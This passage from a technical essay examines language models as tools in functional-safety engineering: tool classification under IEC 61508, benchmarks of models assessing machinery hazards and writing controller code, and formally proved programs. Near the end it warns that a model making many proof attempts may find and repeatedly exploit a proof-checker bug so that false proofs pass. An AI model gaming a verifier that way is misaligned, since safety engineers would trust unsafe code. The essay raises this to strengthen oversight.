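| T2 | An error can hide a defect in the program but can't create one | Static analysis tool | Writing tests |
| T3 | The output can contribute, directly or indirectly, to the executable code | Optimising compiler | Writing controller code |

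Classifying hazard listing as T1 is debatable, because the list determines which safety functions get programmed. EL-Sayed makes a similar objection to the standard's treatment of safety analysis tools in general. A T1 tool needs no qualification or risk analysis, even if its errors affect safety. The standard therefore requires the least evidence for hazard listing, where a mistake could leave a hazard with no protection.

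For a T3 tool, engineers need evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation, and they have to qualify each new version. A compiler can meet this requirement because the programming language's definition determines what the compiled program should do. A general-purpose model has no comparable specification. The standard also refers to effective measures against failures caused by faults in a tool, and for a language model the realistic measure is to check every program it writes.

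This is also a way around TR 5469, which lists no adequate methods for a class III model at B1 or B2. Engineers can read a short controller program line by line, even though they can't verify the weights of the model that wrote it. If they verify the program as thoroughly as they would a colleague's, the safety argument can rest on the program and doesn't have to assume that the model is reliable.

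The third edition of IEC 61508-3 will contain new requirements for development tools in Annex H, according to the register entry from IEC (2026). EL-Sayed described the planned scheme in 2024, so the final text may differ. It sets a minimum qualification level for a tool, from 1 to 4, based on the tool's impact on functional safety and on how well its users can detect its errors. For tools that generate code, the levels are:

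| Impact on functional safety | Users detect errors in the tool's direct input or output | Users detect errors in data derived from it | No such detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | none | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

If the impact grade follows the SIL, a model that wrote the SIL 2 pressure trip would need no qualification as long as engineers could detect its errors in the code itself. Without any such check, it would need qualification at level 2, for which the plan highly recommends evidence from the tool's history of use. Few language models stay in service long enough to build up much of that evidence.

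### Hazards and integrity levels

If a model leaves out 2% of real hazards, the PFD for each omitted hazard is 1, not 0.02, because nobody builds a safety function for it. For example, gas cools as it expands, and very cold steel can crack at ordinary pressure. If the hazard list omits this, the vessel has no low-temperature trip. The omission is a systematic failure, and the pressure trip would still pass all its tests. If the vessel became cold enough to crack once in 100 years, it would fail 0.01 times a year, which is 2,000 times the tolerable frequency.

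A wrong integrity level usually does less damage. If the model set the pressure trip's target PFD at 0.05 instead of 0.005, engineers would build a sound SIL 1 trip, and the vessel would burst ten times as often as the company tolerates.

The most detailed measurements of how models choose levels come from machinery. The machinery standard ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions from performance level a to performance level e, the strictest. An engineer answers three questions about each hazard:

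- Is the likely injury slight or serious?
- Are people exposed to the hazard seldom or often?
- Can they avoid the harm, or is that scarcely possible?

A chart called a risk graph converts the three answers into the required level. Three favourable answers give level a, and three unfavourable ones give level e.

Iyenghar (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Reasoning LLMs in Machinery Functional Safety Risk Assessment*, asked six reasoning models for the required level for each hazard in two sets of 100. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, o3-mini, o4-mini, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek Reasoner. Descriptions in the first set used the standard's terms for all three answers. A safety engineer wrote the second set in everyday language, with phrases such as "hands inside a nip area during setup". Each model ran five times with each of six prompts, four of which appear in the table.

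| Prompt | Accuracy with standard wording | Accuracy with the engineer's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard description only | as low as 45% (o3-mini) | about 55% to 60% for several models |
| Step-by-step instructions without the rules | 40% to 99% | usually more variable than with the rules |
| The standard's rules | at least 92%, often about 99% | usually the best of the prompts without examples, or close to it |
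| The rules and similar past hazards | about 98% or higher | 70% to 99% |

The other two prompts combined step-by-step instructions with the rules, and one of them also included past hazards. On the standard wording, o3-mini performed much worse with the prompt that included past hazards.

High scores on the first set mainly show that models can look up a result in a chart, which a few lines of ordinary code could do without error. The second set is closer to real work. With past hazards added, Claude Opus 4.1 was 99% accurate on this set, but DeepSeek Reasoner was only 72% accurate and o3-mini 70%. Models sometimes copied a judgement from a past hazard when it didn't apply to the new one. For example, if the past case described avoidance as "scarcely possible", a model might give the same answer for the new case and raise the level from b to c or from d to e.

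Such an error makes the machine more expensive but not more dangerous. Underestimating the required level is more serious, especially for hazards that need level e. Every model identified all the level e hazards in the first set when the prompt included the rules, but some missed a few without them. Recall stayed nearly perfect on the second set, except for DeepSeek Reasoner when it also received past hazards. But the sets are too small to show that the miss rate is very low. If a set contained 12 level e hazards, finding all of them would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate as high as 22%.

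Iyenghar recommends having the model answer only the three questions and letting ordinary software apply the risk graph. This is sensible because a reviewer can check each answer against the hazard description more easily than a single letter. One engineer wrote the whole second set. Newer models would probably score higher. Repeated runs differed by 3 to 5% even at the most repeatable settings available.

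The models in that study were given the hazards, and there is less evidence on how well models find hazards themselves. In an earlier study, *Clever Hans in the Loop?* (2025), Iyenghar used ChatGPT to analyse motorised gates, autonomous transport vehicles, weaving machines and rotary printing presses. The results agreed completely with the reference analyses, but only after an expert had given feedback and ChatGPT had revised its work. This shows that an expert can correct the model, but it doesn't show that the model would have been right without one. ChatGPT also suggested some additional scenarios, which is useful in a first draft.

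Later comparisons also support using models as assistants. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini each work on their own through two established methods of safety analysis, and found weaknesses in both models' work. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Seldon (2025) compared hazard analyses, safety goals and safety requirements from models with those of experienced engineers. Seldon concludes that models can help with documentation, traceability and passing on knowledge, but as a supplement to human expertise rather than a replacement.

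Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* describes a more controlled way to use a model. The model first drafts a list of what the system should do, and an engineer corrects it. The model then proposes hazards from the corrected list. After another review, it suggests ratings, which the tool uses to calculate a SIL. In a presentation with the same title, researchers report a small trial involving people and robots working together. The method produced a better list of hazards than an ordinary chatbot and took experts less time than a workshop, but the list was less complete than one from experts alone.

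The vessel's hazard list most needs to be complete, because reviewers spot a wrong item more easily than a missing one. Engineers should therefore write their own list before reading the model's, then combine the two. That way, the model's list can add hazards but can't easily distract engineers from those they would have found themselves.

### Controller code

An industrial controller reads its inputs, runs its program and updates its outputs in repeated cycles called scans. Engineers often program it in Structured Text, a language defined in the standard IEC 61131-3.

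Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, gave eight models 301 tasks in this language and compared each program's outputs with those of a reference program after every scan. With one attempt per task, 84.9% of the programs compiled, but only 74.6% matched the reference throughout. GPT-5.5 did best, at 84.4%. The models passed 87% of the tasks whose reference program had up to 20 lines, but only 49% of those whose reference program had more than 80. The higher pass rate on short programs is encouraging for a pressure trip, which needs only a short program.

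Many of the faults appeared only briefly. One program produced wrong outputs for two scans, until a reset brought it back into agreement with the reference. Checking only the final scan would have missed 98 of the 157 faulty programs from five of the models, and checking every fifth scan would have missed 34. Engineers who test a model's trip program should therefore compare the valve command with the reference after every scan.

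Chen and colleagues raised the pass rate to 83.3% by having each model write five programs, repairing those that didn't compile, and using tests that the same model had written in a separate conversation to choose one. They point out that a model can put the same misunderstanding into both the program and the tests. Because the same model serves as a T3 tool when it writes the program and a T2 tool when it writes the tests, the tests provide little independent protection against mistakes in the program.

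*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connects model-written programs to simulated equipment that moves devices and handles workpieces. The researchers ran its 100 tasks in 473 combinations of task and operating conditions. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of the easy cases, which involve one basic function, and 25% of the hard cases, where separate jobs share equipment. Its programs broke a safety rule in 65% of the hard motion-control runs and 32% of the hard material-handling runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in about 97% of the easy cases, and its programs broke no safety rules in any of them.

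A fixed-limit trip is most like the easy tasks, but the benchmark contains no pressure vessels, and nobody has checked its simulated equipment against measurements from real machines. The percentages also can't be used in a PFD calculation, because they give the chance that a program contains a fault, and a faulty trip program might fail on every overpressure or only on a very rare one.

When language models write both a program and the properties it has to satisfy, the same mistake can appear in both. This caused one failure in the same experiment, where Kim and colleagues tested a version of Agents4PLC, a system that works this way. The program had to pass a workpiece to a receiver. Both the program and the properties required the receiver to confirm that it had the workpiece before the gripper let go, but the receiver could confirm this only after the release. The program passed its checks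 and then waited forever. A trip with a similar error might wait for a signal that the valve had closed before commanding it to close.

### Programs with a proof

The case for using a model is much better if engineers write down exactly what the program must do and a proof checker confirms that it does so for every possible input. For the pressure trip, the specification could have three parts:

1. If the reading is above 12 bar, the program commands the valve to close by the end of the same scan.
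2. The command remains "close" until an operator resets the trip.
3. If no reading since the last reset has been above 12 bar, the command is "open".

The third part matters because a program that always commanded "close" would satisfy the other two.

A language model can then write the program and the proof. The checker is ordinary software that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. When the model makes a mistake, the checker rejects the attempt and the model tries again, so a high error rate mainly increases computing time.

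The table assumes that all correct programs pass the check. It compares tests that miss 1 in 20 wrong programs with a proof checker that misses 1 in a million.

| Share of the model's programs that are wrong | Wrong programs among those that pass the tests | Wrong programs among those that pass the proof checker |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 in 48 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| 1% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 99 million |

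The better model makes a large practical difference when the program is checked with tests, but little when it is proved to meet its specification, because both models' errors are then negligible beside the chance of a mistake in the specification. If that chance is 1%, the proved program has about a 1% chance of a design fault whichever model wrote it. Littlewood and Rushby's two-channel argument also requires the probability of a design fault for its simple channel.

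Models could already do some of this work in 2025. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82.2% of the tasks in Dafny (a language designed for such proofs), 44.2% in Verus (which works with the programming language Rust) and 26.8% in Lean (which mathematicians also use). The checker rejected the failed attempts, so the 73% failure rate in Lean is not the error rate of accepted programs.

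Proof tools for industrial controllers exist too. *SemaPLC* (2026) used two of them, PLCverif and nuXmv, to check model-written Structured Text against properties derived from the requirements, and counted every inconclusive result as a failure. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) describes a wide gap between research on such tools and engineering practice. It also warns that many of these tools use bounded model checking, which examines only a limited number of scans. If a controller runs ten scans a second, a check of 100 scans covers its first ten seconds, but the first demand on the trip may come years later.

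A method called k-induction can prove that a property holds for any number of scans. The tool first shows that the property holds for the first k scans, and then that whenever it has held for k scans in a row, it also holds in the next one.

According to IEC, the third edition of IEC 61508-3 clarifies its requirements for formal methods throughout software development and refers to IEC TS 61508-3-2, a 2024 technical specification. The proof checker would be a T2 tool, because an error in it could hide a defect in the trip but couldn't create one.

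### What a proof leaves uncovered

A proof can't correct a wrong specification. If somebody writes 21 bar where the limit should be 12, the model will produce a program that provably ignores a pressure of 15 bar. A condition can also make a specification too weak. If the first part applied only "if the transmitter is healthy", a program that never marked the transmitter as healthy would satisfy that part without ever closing the valve. An engineer who knows the hazard should therefore write the specification, or at least derive it independently of the model that writes the program. A specification for a trip takes a few lines, but one for a large control system may be harder to write than the code.

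The proof may also cover only part of the software. de Moura (2026) reports in *Lean* that a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved it correct. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. On its own, this theorem would also hold for a program that compressed nothing, so the choice of theorems matters as much as the proofs.

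*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt in April 2026 to break this software. A Claude agent ran it about 106 million times on automatically generated inputs and found no memory errors in the proved code. It found two bugs elsewhere, one in the part that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about, and one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses. A trip also relies on supporting software, including the compiler and the controller's operating system, which engineers have to assess separately.

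Proof checkers have faults as well. In July 2026, Lean (2026) announced that it had repaired a bug that let a malicious program make the checker accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. A separate checker, nanoda, had a different bug, and a single false proof could exploit both. An advisory on the security site Openwall (2026) dates the discovery to three days after somebody published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The advisory tells organisations that use Lean for security-critical work to recheck their existing proofs with the repaired version.

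Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another route to a false proof. For one unusual input, a text function returned nothing under Lean's logic, but its compiled version returned the whole text. Researchers at the security company combined the two results into a contradiction, from which they could "prove" anything. This worked only because the proof used an option called native_decide, which makes a proof depend on Lean's compiler as well as its small logical core. Lean can list every assumption behind a proof, so an assessor can ask for this list and reject proofs that depend on the compiler.

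These bugs make the 1-in-a-million figure in the earlier table less reliable. That figure is based on treating each wrong program as a separate random test of the checker, but a model that makes thousands of attempts may find a flaw and use it repeatedly. Engineers can reduce this risk by running the finished proof through a second, independently written checker and by having someone read the program, which is feasible for a trip.

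Timing and hardware need separate evidence. A proof that the program commands "close" within one scan doesn't show how long a scan takes on the real controller, or that the valve closes within 10 seconds. It also doesn't make the valve less likely to seize. If the transmitter freezes at 9 bar during an overpressure, the program will command "open", as its specification requires.
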